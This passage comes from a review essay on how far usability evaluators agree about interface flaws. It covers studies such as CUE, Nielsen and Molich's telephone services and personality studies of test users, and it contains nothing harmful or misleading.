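Part of the difference must come from the test users. Law and Hvannberg studied this in a test of an online platform for exchanging teaching materials. Seventeen people in several European countries tried it in English, German, Icelandic or Slovenian. The same two evaluators extracted the flaws from all the sessions, which left 88 after seven translation problems were set aside. The average user ran into 14% of the 88 flaws. Forty-one occurred with only one user, and none with more than nine.

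Any-two agreement between the users, with each user's problems treated as an evaluator's list, was 9% overall and ranged from 9% to 32% within the four language groups. Two evaluators who thought exactly alike would still have produced very different lists if they had each tested a few different users. Even among the 23 severe problems, five occurred with only one user. Experience with computers and databases affected which problems appeared. Five severe problems occurred only with users who rated themselves as experienced, and another five only with those who did not.

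Lindgaard and Chattratichart (2007), cited by Woolrych and colleagues, found that the choice of tasks affected the number of problems a test uncovered more than the number of users did. CUE-1 didn't separate the effects of users, tasks and evaluators, so its 4% shows how much the work of whole teams can differ, rather than how differently two people judge the same evidence.

### Disagreement about serious flaws

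Evaluators agree somewhat more about serious flaws, but they still differ over many of them. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John report in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998) that all four evaluators in their study found the same 41% of the severe problems, about twice the share for problems of every kind, while 22% of the severe problems were found by only one evaluator. Among Capra's 44 evaluators, agreement was 37% for all problems and 50% for severe ones.

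The CUE-9 participants who watched moderated sessions found, on average, 33% of all the problems and 50% of those that at least one person had rated critical or serious. For the unmoderated sessions, the figures were 32% and 40%. Some of this increase comes from how serious problems were defined. The more people who reported a problem, the more chances it had to get a high rating from at least one of them, so the "serious" group contains a disproportionate share of problems that many people found.

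Evaluators who notice the same flaw may still disagree about how much it matters. In CUE-9, 24% of the problems that several people reported from the moderated sessions were rated critical by one participant and minor by another, as were 30% of those from the unmoderated sessions. The organisers repeated the exercise in Chemnitz later that year with 16 other professionals and a reworded severity scale, but the ratings were no more consistent.

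The four evaluators in the 1998 study also each chose the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93. No problem was in all four top tens. Eleven were in more than one, and four of those eleven had each been found by only one or two evaluators originally. A company that hired only one evaluator could easily have missed a problem that several would have ranked among the worst.

Kappa is appropriate for ratings of a fixed list. When Law and Hvannberg's two evaluators first sorted problems into severe, moderate and minor, their kappa was 0.64. This is respectable, but the two had already worked through some of the sessions together.

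### Vague goals, procedures and criteria

In their review, *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen found that evaluators disagreed substantially whether they used heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthroughs or think-aloud tests, and for simple systems as well as complex ones. None of the three methods was consistently better than the others, and even the fixed questions of the cognitive walkthrough did not make evaluators agree. They attribute the disagreement to three kinds of vagueness.

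Evaluators are often unsure what the system is supposed to achieve, so they set or emphasise different tasks. The instructions for testing the United Airlines website did not specify a class of seat, and one participant searched for the cheapest first-class ticket. An evaluator could regard that as a failure or as a reasonable reading of the task. The site also displayed travel insurance more prominently than the details of the customer's chosen flight. Sauro and colleagues suspect that the airline did this on purpose, because insurance is profitable. Whether an evaluator counts it as a flaw depends on whether they are considering the passenger's interests or the airline's.

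Vague procedures lead to what Hertzum and Jacobsen call anchoring, a term from psychology for staying too close to one's starting point. An evaluator may start from their own experience of the system. Evaluator C, for instance, reported that the site did not make clear why it labelled certain flights "Recommended", although none of the participants had mentioned this. C had apparently been confused personally and had recorded the confusion as a test observation.

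If nobody has defined a usability problem, evaluators can count almost anything as one. Evaluator Y, for example, listed as a problem that a participant first selected one traveller and added a second later, even though the participant then completed the booking without trouble.

All three explanations are about the evaluators' instructions rather than their character. Personality may still matter, because a person with vague instructions has to fall back on their own habits and knowledge, but Hertzum and Jacobsen did not test whether it does. If they are right about the causes, evaluators who share goals and criteria should agree more.

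Law and Hvannberg's experience is consistent with that. Their two evaluators began by analysing the German sessions separately, but agreed so little that they stopped to work through several sessions together. They later negotiated a common list. When they repeated the analysis about two months after the first attempt, their agreement with each other was 71%. This was not far below their agreement with their own earlier results, which was 79% for one and 83% for the other. But both may have remembered the negotiated list, which would have raised their agreement.

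### False alarms

When criteria are vague, evaluators report some flaws that don't exist. Any-two agreement treats these false alarms the same as real flaws, so it rises when two evaluators make the same mistake. Perhaps more often, only one evaluator reports a given false alarm, which lowers agreement. Sauro and colleagues calculate that agreement in the United Airlines study would have been about 36% instead of 41% if they had kept the 23 entries they removed.

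False alarms are a bigger problem in heuristic evaluation, where the evaluators have no test users to watch. Woolrych and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly 100 students, working in 20 groups, predicted the problems users would have with a system. User tests designed to check the predictions confirmed only about a third of them. Dozens of predictions were wrong about what the system could do. In other cases, the students had underestimated the users, who got past the predicted difficulties without noticing them. The tests also revealed serious problems that none of the groups had predicted.

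A longer report form reduced the false alarms. It asked the student evaluators how they had found each problem and why they had kept or discarded it. In two follow-up studies, the share of predictions that user tests confirmed rose from 31% to between 48% and 63%. The students did not find a larger share of the real problems, so the form seems to have improved only their ability to reject wrong predictions.

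Woolrych and colleagues explain the successes and failures largely by what evaluators knew or wrongly believed about the users, the tasks and the product. The same evaluator could apply this knowledge well to one prediction and badly to another. A long list can therefore come from someone who is perceptive or from someone who rarely rejects a possible flaw. A researcher comparing lists with personality scores would first have to check whether the reported flaws are real, because otherwise a trait that made people less critical of their own ideas would look like a talent for finding flaws.

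### Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw

Every agreement figure in this literature depends on matching, which means deciding whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. One United Airlines evaluator wrote that the difference between the economy options was unclear, and another wrote the same about "flight tiers/prices". The researchers counted these as one flaw. A stricter reader might have counted them as two, since the second report could also cover business class.

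Decisions about how to match reports can change the measured agreement considerably. Suppose two evaluators submit ten reports each. A matcher who finds four pairs gets an agreement of 4 out of 16 distinct problems, or 25%, while a more generous matcher who finds six pairs gets 6 out of 14, or 43%. Broad descriptions of problems are also easier to match than detailed accounts of each incident. Even a single report can be hard to classify. Sauro and colleagues cite the same remark, that the flight details should be where the insurance message was, as an example of both a flaw they merged with another and a suggestion they removed.

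Despite this, Sauro found only one study in his collection in which the researchers explained how they had decided what matched. In the others, the authors usually judged the matches themselves.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) made the strongest case that matching, or deciding which reported problems are the same, is a large part of the evaluator effect. Fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and then matched the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction matched the same problems independently. Agreement between the evaluators was about 40%, and roughly similar whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching. Sauro lists 41% for the experts' matching and 47% for the student teams'. But the individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same.

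*Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), by the same two researchers, found that the choice of matching technique changed both the number of unique problems and how the descriptions were grouped. In the study, 52 novices matched one set of problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One group matched problems that had similar solutions, another grouped problems as they would to set priorities for the product's owner, and the other two used published schemes for analysing usability problems.

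Discussion may not help much either. In an earlier study by Law and Hvannberg, evaluators tended to merge more problems when they worked together than when they worked alone. *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020) tested this again with 45 novices, each of whom combined four lists into one either alone or with a partner, and found no significant difference between the two.

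Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers should not assume a correct matching exists. They prefer to see matching as a way for people to make sense of the problems they have found. Hornbæk goes further in *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* (2010), where he lists the assumption that usability problems are real as one of the field's dogmas. On this view, a figure such as 41% reflects the evaluators, the reports and the matcher together, and even a very careful study could not measure a true level of agreement.

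This is a serious objection to precise figures, but most of the disagreement between evaluators seems to survive it. The two CUE-1 teams listed 100 problems between them and had two in common. For their agreement to reach the 41% found in the United Airlines study, a generous matcher would have had to find about 30 matching pairs. Raising agreement between Y and C from 48% to just over 80% would have required a match on C's list for every one of Y's 14 flaws. When Hornbæk and Frøkjær changed the matchers, overall agreement moved by only a few percentage points.

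If two people disagree about which reports describe the same flaw, they will also disagree about which flaws only one evaluator found. This matters for any claim that curious people find unusual flaws, because an evaluator who describes a common flaw in an unusual way may get credit for finding a new one. The same problem arises with reports of unwanted AI behaviour. To guard against it, a researcher could have several people match the reports without knowing who wrote them, and check whether the relation with personality holds under each person's matching.

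## Whether a good evaluator is good a second time

Two evaluators may find mostly different problems in one system because of luck, or because of a lasting difference between them, such as one always noticing bad wording and the other always noticing bad navigation. Their results on that system alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Equally skilled evaluators can differ widely by chance in how many flaws they find in one system. In the four experiments that Nielsen and Molich reported in 1990, an evaluator who did better than three-quarters of the group found roughly twice as many flaws as one who did better than only a quarter. One of the systems, a telephone service for bus passengers, had 34 known flaws, and the average evaluator found 20% of them. If everyone had had the same 20% chance of noticing each flaw, evaluators at those two ranks would still have found about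 eight flaws and five, a ratio of 1.6. To learn how much of such a gap is skill, a researcher has to test the same people on another system.

### The same students on two telephone services

Nielsen and Molich did this with 34 computer science students who were taking a course in interface design and had heard a lecture on the nine principles. Besides the bus service, called Transport, the students examined Savings, which let a savings bank's customers hear their balance or the current exchange rates. On average, each student found 26% of the 48 known flaws in Savings. Four flaws were inconsistencies between the two services. For example, the # key ended a command in one and returned the caller to the main menu in the other. Because these four counted as flaws in both systems, the researchers left them out when they compared each student's two scores.

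They reported an R² of 0.33, or a correlation of about 0.57. They called this "very weak" and thought evaluators might have very little consistent ability.

This seems too pessimistic. R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other could account for, and luck affects both scores. If the two services measured ability about equally well, the correlation itself better estimates how much of the variation in a single score comes from consistent differences between students. That estimate, 57%, is high compared with the 12% to 32% for single tasks in the school and military tests that Shavelson and colleagues compared. Averaging a student's scores over three such services would give a reliability of 0.80. But with only 34 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.29 to 0.76.

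The same students produced very different lists. Sauro gives their any-two agreement for Savings as 26%. A group can therefore show both low agreement and fairly stable differences in ability.

Nielsen and Molich also found that good evaluators did not always find everything that poor ones found. Some poor evaluators found hard flaws, and some good ones overlooked easy flaws. Someone who knew only how many people had found each flaw could have predicted 80% of the individual hits and misses. Assuming a strict ranking of evaluators and flaws raised this to just 85%.

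The correlation of 0.57 probably overstates how consistent evaluators are in general. Both systems were telephone services, and Nielsen and Molich expected less consistency across more varied interfaces. A student who took the coursework seriously would have done better on both. Reporting habits could also have contributed, since the researchers credited any mention of a known flaw, even an incomplete one, and did not formally analyse false alarms, which they thought were rare. A student who wrote down every passing doubt could therefore have scored well twice without being especially perceptive.

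### Later studies with more than one task

Few researchers seem to have followed this up. Sauro's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* describes a small study of two car-rental websites, Enterprise and Budget. Two of the four evaluators had more than 30 years' experience each, and the other two had just had a short introduction to the method. All four looked for problems with finding a rental office and booking a car on each site.

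The four found 22 flaws between them. One expert and one novice shared the top score of 68%, and six of the flaws were found only by novices. For instance, one novice clicked "see car details" expecting to add a child seat there, but the site offered extras only at the next step.

Sauro combines the results for the two sites and does not report whether the evaluators who did well on Enterprise also did well on Budget. Four evaluators would be too few to tell, because a correlation between their scores on the two sites would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The article's 57% average agreement counts flaws that both evaluators missed as agreement, so it is not comparable with the any-two agreement in other studies.

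*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4 with ten freelance professionals. Five evaluated a flat-rental app and the other five a language-learning app, so no one has scores on both apps to compare. But each person did four tasks, and as the professionals went on, they found a smaller share of the flaws and wrote shorter descriptions. One wrote a full sentence about a confusing change in a header, but when a similar problem came up later, wrote only "Pagination unclear".

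GPT-4 showed no such decline, and its results stayed stable when the researchers repeated the evaluation over three months, but they did not retest the professionals. If people tire this quickly, a repeat study has to vary the order of the systems, or researchers won't be able to tell a hard system from one that came last.

Data for a better estimate may already exist. In *Enhancing Usability Assessment with a Novel Heuristics-Based Approach* (Pascual Almenara, Granollers Saltiveri and colleagues, 2024), 15 experts from one company evaluated the websites of four supermarkets and four banks. If each expert evaluated several sites, their individual scores would show whether the same people did well on both supermarket and bank sites.

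### General skill and knowledge of the interface

Nielsen and Molich's students all had about the same training. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) compared evaluators with different amounts of training. They read a printed dialogue between a telephone banking system and a customer who wanted to move $1,000 from savings to checking. The customer had to enter the amount as 100,000 cents, and was told that "this function" was not available to them only after confirming the transfer.

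Thirty-one computer science students with no training in usability found an average of 22% of the 16 known flaws. Nineteen usability specialists found 41%, and 14 specialists who also had experience with telephone interfaces found 60%.

The gap between the two groups of specialists comes largely from five flaws. Nielsen singled them out because the telephone specialists' detection rates were at least 30 percentage points higher than the other group's. The averages below are calculated from Nielsen's rates for each flaw.

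| Flaws | Students | Usability specialists | Telephone specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five with the largest gaps | 12% | 32% | 73% |
| The other eleven | 26% | 45% | 54% |
| All sixteen | 22% | 41% | 60% |

All five concern using a telephone, or hearing a dialogue instead of reading it on a screen. For example, the system said "Enter one for account information", so callers had to remember each number before they knew what it was for. Seventy-one per cent of the telephone specialists objected to this, compared with 11% of the other specialists. Putting the number first is probably better on a screen, so someone who knew only screens had little reason to object.

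Nielsen concludes that the telephone specialists did better because they knew this kind of interface, not necessarily because they were better usability specialists in general. The table supports this, although setting aside the largest gaps is bound to make the remaining difference look small. A stronger test would give both groups an ordinary screen interface and see whether the telephone specialists still did better.

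Neither the students nor the ordinary specialists had any particular expertise in telephone interfaces, so that cannot explain the difference between them. The difference was about 20 percentage points for both sets of flaws, which suggests that usability training or experience helps quite generally. But the groups were different people, and those who choose a career in usability may have been better at noticing flaws to begin with.

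*Heuristic Evaluation Quality Score (HEQS)* describes an online contest in November 2007 in which more experienced evaluators also tended to do better. Twenty contestants each spent an hour looking for flaws in a website that gives advice about medical symptoms, and judges scored them by the number and severity of the flaws. Usability experience accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.55.

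Experience in healthcare made no significant difference, but most of the contestants had little or none, and the site was meant for the general public. Seventeen of the 20 rated their chance of winning at 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to how well people did.

### Variation among flaws and among evaluators

Flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. In the bus service, 62% of Nielsen and Molich's students noticed that the system jumped back to the main menu without warning. Only 12% noticed that callers had to know which department of the bus company ran a bus, although the public knew the buses by number.

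Martin Schmettow has done much of the work on how to model such differences. Schmettow (2008), in *Heterogeneity in the usability evaluation process*, objects that the usual models assume one constant probability of detection. If n evaluators each have the same chance p of finding any flaw, the number who find a given flaw should vary from flaw to flaw with a variance of

n × p × (1 − p)

A variance much larger than the binomial model predicts is a sign that some flaws are easier to find than others. Schmettow tested several published datasets and found uneven probabilities in most of them. His alternative, the beta-binomial model, replaces the single probability with a distribution of probabilities.

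Some flaws are easier to find than others, as CUE-4, one of Molich's comparative evaluations, shows. Seventeen professional teams evaluated the booking site of a New York hotel. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, reduced the teams' roughly 600 reports to 145 distinct flaws, so about four teams reported the average flaw. If all flaws had been equally easy to find, about ten would have been on only one team's list. Instead, 54 were, while 16 of the 17 teams reported the most obvious flaw.

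Differences in skill between the teams could not have produced this pattern. If some evaluators are better than others but all flaws are equally visible, the number of evaluators who find each flaw varies slightly less than the formula predicts. Differences in skill show up in how many flaws each evaluator finds. In CUE-4 those totals ranged from 20 to 50, but they are a poor measure of skill because the organisers capped them at 50, and seven teams had 49 or 50.

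Schmettow's models therefore provide more information about flaws than about evaluators. Schmettow and Vietze's models include evaluators' ability, but the two researchers demonstrated them with three scenarios and simulation programs. This shows how one could measure differences in ability, but not how large they are among real evaluators. The later model in *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* estimates how complete a search for flaws is. It allows some flaws to be easier to see than others but treats sessions as interchangeable.

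Evaluators agree more when some flaws are easier to find than others, even if the evaluators have nothing in common. On average, students found 26% of the flaws in Savings. If all the flaws had been equally easy to find, the agreement between two students searching independently would have been only 15%. The actual agreement was also 26%, and the difference probably comes from obvious flaws that many students found. Such flaws are of little use for comparing evaluators. Flaws that about half the evaluators find would be more informative in a repeat study.

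### From stable skill to personality

Some people are better than others at finding flaws, and they keep part of that advantage when they move to a similar interface. The direct evidence for this is a single correlation from 34 students. There is better evidence that training and experience matter, neither of which is a personality trait. *Heuristic Evaluation Quality Score (HEQS)* cites a study by Kirmani and Rajasekaran (2007) in which the quality of 26 evaluators' work improved by 48.4% with training. Neither Nielsen and Molich nor the organisers of the 2007 contest report measuring personality.

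Nielsen and Molich's correlation also covers only how many flaws each student found, not which ones. If curious people find unusual flaws and orderly people find inconsistencies, the same student should have found similar kinds of flaws in both services. The researchers did not report whether this happened, and they had too little data to tell, because the average student found only about 19 flaws across both services, or about one per service for each of the nine principles.

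The 2007 contest had the same limitation, because each contestant evaluated only one website. One contestant found five times as many navigation problems as another, who found five times as many of the most serious flaws as the first. These differences could reflect two lasting styles of evaluation, or they could be chance.

Even if Nielsen and Molich had given their students a personality questionnaire, they might not have detected a link between personality and finding flaws. Suppose a trait had a true correlation of 0.3 with students' general ability to find flaws. With a reliability of 0.57 for the flaw scores and 0.8 for the questionnaire, the expected correlation on one service would be about 0.20. They would have needed about 190 students to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

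## Personality and cognitive style as predictors of the flaws people find

Researchers have rarely given evaluators a psychological test and compared the scores with the flaws they found. In usability research, only one study seems to have done so, and it measured a cognitive style instead of personality. Other researchers have given personality questionnaires to software testers and to participants in usability tests.

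### Field independence in heuristic evaluation

*Effect of Evaluators' Cognitive Style on Heuristic Evaluation* (Ling and Salvendy, 2009) compared ten field-independent people with ten field-dependent people. Field-dependent people find it harder to separate a detail from its surroundings and tend to take in a scene as a whole. On a crowded web page, a field-independent evaluator might quickly notice that one button has a different label from the same button elsewhere.

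The field-independent group did significantly better on thoroughness, validity, effectiveness and sensitivity. Sensitivity usually means how well someone tells real signals from false ones. Usability researchers usually calculate the other measures like this:

thoroughness = real flaws found / all real flaws in the interface

validity = real flaws found / all flaws reported

effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

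Suppose an interface has 40 real flaws and an evaluator reports 20, of which 12 are real. The evaluator's thoroughness is 0.30, validity is 0.60 and effectiveness is 0.18.

The differences between the groups were very large. For thoroughness, the reported t-value of 3.49 corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. A gap that size would put the average field-independent evaluator ahead of about 94% of field-dependent ones. With ten people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 standard deviations, so the true gap could be much smaller. The gap was 1.9 standard deviations for validity and 2.3 for effectiveness, but effectiveness is not separate evidence if it is the product of thoroughness and validity.

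The field-independent evaluators found more real flaws and had a lower proportion of false alarms. Their higher validity suggests that they were not simply less critical of their own ideas.

It is less clear whether field independence is a style or an ability. If it is a style, field-dependent evaluators should be better at finding some kinds of flaws, such as a confusing overall structure that nobody would notice by looking at single buttons. Ling and Salvendy report no performance measure on which field-dependent evaluators did better. The field-dependent group felt more guided during the evaluation, and the field-independent group felt that problems were easier to find.

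People who do well on the hidden-shape test also tend to do well on intelligence tests. The two groups may therefore have differed in general reasoning, or in skill at visual search, which helps with both hidden shapes and crowded screens. A researcher could also give evaluators a reasoning test and check whether field independence still predicts results among people with equal scores. Without such a check, the study is better evidence that ability matters than that temperament does.

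### Extraverted test users

Studies of test users usually have a practical aim. If some users reveal more problems than others, a company could recruit more people like them and run fewer sessions.

Burnett and Ditsikas (2006), in *Personality as A-Criterion for Selecting Usability Testing Participants*, used a Myers-Briggs test to choose five strongly extraverted and five strongly introverted people. The test sorts people into types by four either-or preferences, one of which is extraversion or introversion. The researchers encouraged all ten to think aloud while they used an online shop. The extraverts found 40% more problems than the introverts, and the correlation between extraversion and the number of problems found was 0.86.

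The Myers-Briggs questionnaire is probably not the main weakness of this study. Psychologists often criticise it for turning continuous traits into types, but its extraversion scale correlates fairly well with Big Five extraversion.

For a master's thesis, *The effect of personality in sample selection for usability testing*, Vassar gave the Myers-Briggs to 43 people and kept the 20 who qualified as extraverts or introverts, ten of each. These 20 carried out five tasks in an online shop. The correlation was 0.85, and the thesis reports that the extraverts found 96% of all problems and the introverts 28%.

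These percentages probably describe what each group found together. If a single extravert could reveal 96% of the problems, one session would almost be enough to test a website, but the average user in Law and Hvannberg's test ran into only 14% of the flaws. Ten people would together reveal about 96% of the problems if each had a 27% chance of revealing any given one, and about 28% if each had a chance of just over 3%. So even if the percentages are group totals, the typical extravert would reveal eight or nine times as many problems as the typical introvert, compared with 1.4 times as many in Burnett and Ditsikas's study.

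In 2016, Alnashri, Alhadreti and Mayhew similarly compared ten extraverts with ten introverts as they thought aloud while using an academic website. *Formatiivisen käytettävyystestauksen testikäyttäjien valinta viiden suuren persoonallisuuden piirteen avulla* (Töyry, 2023) reports that the extraverts again revealed more problems, mainly because they revealed more minor ones. They more often pointed out missing shortcuts, while the introverts more often pointed out inconsistencies. This is one of the few hints that personality might affect which flaws people find as well as how many. The hint is weak because the study did not report significance tests, according to *The Influence of Participants’ Personality on Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Schmidt, Wittmann and Wolff, 2019).

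All three studies left out people in the middle of the scale, where most people are. This makes a correlation look stronger than it is in the general population. If ρ is the correlation among people in general, and u is the standard deviation of the trait among the selected people divided by its standard deviation in general, the expected correlation is

ρu / √(1 + ρ²(u² − 1))

Suppose Vassar's participants were the ten highest and ten lowest scorers of the 43. If extraversion scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the participants' scores would be about 1.4 times that of an unselected group, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.40. The reported 0.85 would correspond to about 0.76 in an unselected group. Selection would therefore exaggerate Vassar's result but not account for most of it.

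A correlation of 0.76 would still be extraordinarily high for a personality trait. Measurement error weakens correlations, so even if extraversion alone explained why some people reveal more problems than others, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 could produce this correlation only if the problem counts had a reliability of at least 0.7. That would be high for counts from one session on one website. The counts from Nielsen and Molich's students, who were deliberately looking for flaws, had a reliability of about 0.57.

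### Talking more or finding more

Extraverts may simply talk more. Two users may be equally annoyed by a slow page, but if only one complains, the evaluator may list the problem only for that user. The number of problems and the extraversion score would then both partly measure how talkative the user is.

The extraverts in Vassar's study spoke more words per second and were more comfortable voicing their opinions. In Burnett and Ditsikas's study, extraverts took longer over their sessions, which gave them more time to run into problems or comment on them. In Alnashri and colleagues' study, extraverts found thinking aloud more pleasant. The extra problems they revealed were mostly minor, as one would expect if the introverts had kept small annoyances to themselves. But the extraverts in Vassar's study also revealed more severe problems, which users are less likely to leave unmentioned.

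A study of 26 children partly distinguishes finding problems from talking about them. According to Schmidt and colleagues, Barendregt and three colleagues (2007) let the children play a computer game as they liked while thinking aloud. The researchers had assessed the children's personalities by observation, since children cannot fill in long questionnaires. Curious children mentioned more problems. Extraverted and friendly children revealed a larger proportion of their problems by speaking up unprompted.

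Extraversion was related to how the children revealed problems, and curiosity to how many problems they revealed. Curious children may have found more because they explored more, especially as they could go wherever they wanted in the game. They may also have been more willing to comment on what they noticed.

Schmidt and colleagues did not ask participants to think aloud, because doing so can distort measures such as time. They found 36 usability problems on the website of an adult education centre and designed six tasks that would expose people to them. Thirty-five participants, mostly students, did the tasks and then typed everything good and bad they had noticed into two text boxes. Extraverts took longer over the tasks, with a correlation of 0.44, but they did not write significantly more words or negative points. With 35 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant,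 so the study could have missed a weaker link.

Other results complicate the explanation. In *Effect of Personality Traits on UX Evaluation Metrics* (2019), Liapis, Xenos and colleagues asked 24 people to describe their problems after they finished using a website. The more extraverted half reported an average of 5.67 problems and the other half 4.25. This difference of a third is similar to the 40% in Burnett and Ditsikas's study, but it was not statistically significant (the averages and their spread imply a p-value of about 0.06). Töyry tested a university's mobile app with 30 people who thought aloud as they used it, and found no significant link between extraversion and the number of problems they reported.

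| Study | Test users | Selection | Thinking aloud | Extraversion and number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnett and Ditsikas | 10 | extremes | during tasks | 40% more |
| Vassar | 20 | extremes | feedback during tasks | correlation of 0.85 |
| Alnashri and colleagues | 20 | extremes | during tasks | more, mostly minor |
| Barendregt and colleagues | 26 children | preselected | during play | linked to speaking up |
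| Liapis and colleagues | 24 | students and staff | after tasks | 33% more, not significant |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 35 | mostly students | none | no link with negative remarks |
| Töyry | 30 | 30 of 51 volunteers | during tasks | no significant link |

The very high correlations come from small studies that compared opposite extremes and relied on what users said. More studies found that extraverts had longer sessions, including those by Burnett and Ditsikas, Alnashri and colleagues, and Schmidt and colleagues. In Töyry's hardest task, the correlation between extraversion and time was 0.33, just short of significance. None of these researchers reports problems per minute for each group, which would show whether extraverts found problems faster or only spent longer looking.

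### Too many tests on too few people

Studies that measure all of the Big Five avoid the preoccupation with extraversion, but each additional trait increases the risk of a chance result. If a researcher tests 20 independent correlations and no real link exists, on average one will be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction is a simple precaution that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

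Liapis and colleagues chose a land registry's website that all five users in a pilot test had failed to use successfully. Participants had to measure things on its map, such as the distance between two pillars of a bridge. For each trait, the researchers split the 24 participants at the median into a high and a low group. The less open group reported an average of 5.57 problems and the more open group 4.10 (p = 0.031).

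The reported p-value of 0.031 is significant for a single test, but correcting for five traits lowers the threshold to 0.01. The reported t-value of 2.08 implies a p-value of about 0.049, while 0.031 is roughly what a version of the test gives when it allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. Neither p-value meets the corrected threshold.

The researchers also sorted the problems by Nielsen's ten heuristics, his later version of the nine principles. People who were more emotionally stable reported more cases where the site failed to show what it was doing (p = 0.047). Five traits and ten heuristics make 50 possible comparisons, so two or three significant results would be normal even if personality made no difference.

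Dividing people at the median also wastes about as much information as discarding a third of the participants, because it treats someone just above the middle the same as someone at the top.

The result for openness might also have little to do with noticing flaws. The less open group averaged 12.6 peaks in skin conductance, which the researchers interpret as a sign of stress, compared with 6.3 for the more open group. The less open people may have reported more problems because the site gave them more trouble. That would make them useful as test users, but not necessarily good at evaluating a site themselves.

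Schmidt and colleagues measured the five traits and three "basic needs" (recognition, influence and power, and security), then correlated these eight scales with six outcomes. Six of the 48 correlations were significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The smallest p-value was 0.008, well above the corrected threshold of about 0.001. The outcomes also overlap, so one unusual group of participants could have produced several of the significant results.

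Three of the six significant correlations involved the need for influence and power, which is not a Big Five trait. People who scored high on it completed fewer tasks, took longer and mentioned fewer positive aspects of the site. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that such people become more critical when they feel they have lost control.

Their most impressive result is that personality explained 37% of the variation in task completion. The statistical model used four scales: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, and the need for influence and power. The researchers chose these scales after seeing which ones correlated with task completion, which tends to exaggerate how much a model explains. A standard adjustment for using four predictors with 35 people lowers the figure to 28%, but it doesn't correct for how the researchers chose the scales.

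Completing tasks is also different from finding flaws. Every participant completed at least four of the six tasks, so the model mainly predicts whether someone failed zero, one or two tasks. No combination of traits significantly predicted the number of negative remarks, the outcome closest to a list of flaws.

Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless recommend recruiting people who are extraverted, open, keen on influence and low in neuroticism. They assume that people who fail tasks and take a long time have run into more problems. Töyry checked this assumption on one task and found that the number of problems increased with time (a correlation of 0.58) and with errors (0.64), but had no significant relation to success. A model that predicts success may therefore be a poor predictor of how many problems people run into.

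### Whether the same users reveal problems on every task

Töyry's participants did four tasks in the app: booking a room, using the calendar, finding lunch, and looking up an office and locating it on the map. Together, the participants revealed 65 problems. One ran into five and another into 21, which looks like a large difference between people.

Before relating these totals to personality, Töyry calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of a total's reliability. Alpha approaches 1 if people who score high on one task also score high on the others, and is around zero if their scores are unrelated. Alpha was −0.06 for the number of problems. The totals had a standard deviation of about 4.0, close to the roughly 4.1 expected if each person's results on the four tasks were unrelated.

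In generalizability theory terms, the study found no person variance in the number of problems. Someone who revealed many problems while booking a room was no more likely than anyone else to reveal many while using the calendar. If people have no general tendency to reveal problems, a personality trait cannot predict it. With 30 people the estimate is imprecise, and the true reliability could be as high as about 0.45. Alpha was higher for time (0.44), success (0.38) and errors (0.35), so the participants were somewhat more consistent in how they worked than in how many problems they revealed.

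Nielsen and Molich's students were much more consistent from one telephone service to another, but they were trying to find flaws, and the two services were similar. Töyry's participants were trying to use an app, and completion rates ranged from 30% to 87% across the tasks. According to Töyry, none of the earlier studies of test users' personality mentions checking whether it made sense to add up results from different tasks.

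Because the totals were unreliable, Töyry analysed the tasks separately. In the hardest task, booking a room, people higher in neuroticism revealed fewer problems (correlation −0.38, p = 0.040). The p-value rose to 0.066 when the analysis included the other traits and age, and none of the models combining them was significant overall. Neuroticism had no significant link with time, errors or success, which gives no support to the idea that anxious users gave up sooner and so saw less of the app.

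In the task of finding an office, more agreeable people revealed more minor problems (a correlation of 0.46). Töyry had expected disagreeable people to reveal more problems because they are more willing to criticise. Some participants objected that they would never look for an office that way, and a few refused to do the second half. Töyry suspects that disagreeable participants directed their criticism at the test instead of the app. The explanation is post hoc, but it suggests how a trait could help or hurt depending on what people have to do in a task.

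### Personality and opinions about usability

Larger studies have related personality to how people rate products on the System Usability Scale. People say how far they agree with ten statements about a product, and their answers give a score from 0 to 100.

Schmidt and colleagues describe a 2018 survey in which Kortum and Oswald asked 268 people to rate well-known products such as Microsoft Word and the Nintendo Wii. People who were more open or more agreeable gave higher ratings, while conscientiousness hardly mattered. *The Role of Personality and Cognitive Ability in the Measurement of Usability* (2023) reports on 972 people and seven products, including Google, Excel, a TV remote control and a microwave. Emotional stability and openness predicted the ratings of every product, and conscientiousness predicted the ratings of many. The effects were small to moderate. Scores on a test of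 abstract reasoning did not predict the ratings.

In a survey of 972 people, a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant, but a small laboratory study would miss a link that weak. Sample size may be why none of the five traits was significantly related to usability ratings among Schmidt and colleagues' 35 participants.

However, the people in these surveys gave opinions about products they already knew and did not have to find flaws, which is closer to output rating than to red-teaming. Openness could make someone mind an awkward menu less, and so rate the product higher, without affecting which flaws they notice. The results for reasoning also differ from Ling and Salvendy's, where a measure that resembles an ability test strongly predicted how many flaws people found. Ability may matter more for finding flaws than for judging how bad a product is, but neither survey measured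 both.

### Software testing and code review

Software testers are more like evaluators than test users are, since finding flaws is a tester's job. Researchers can also plant bugs in a program, so they know what there is to find.

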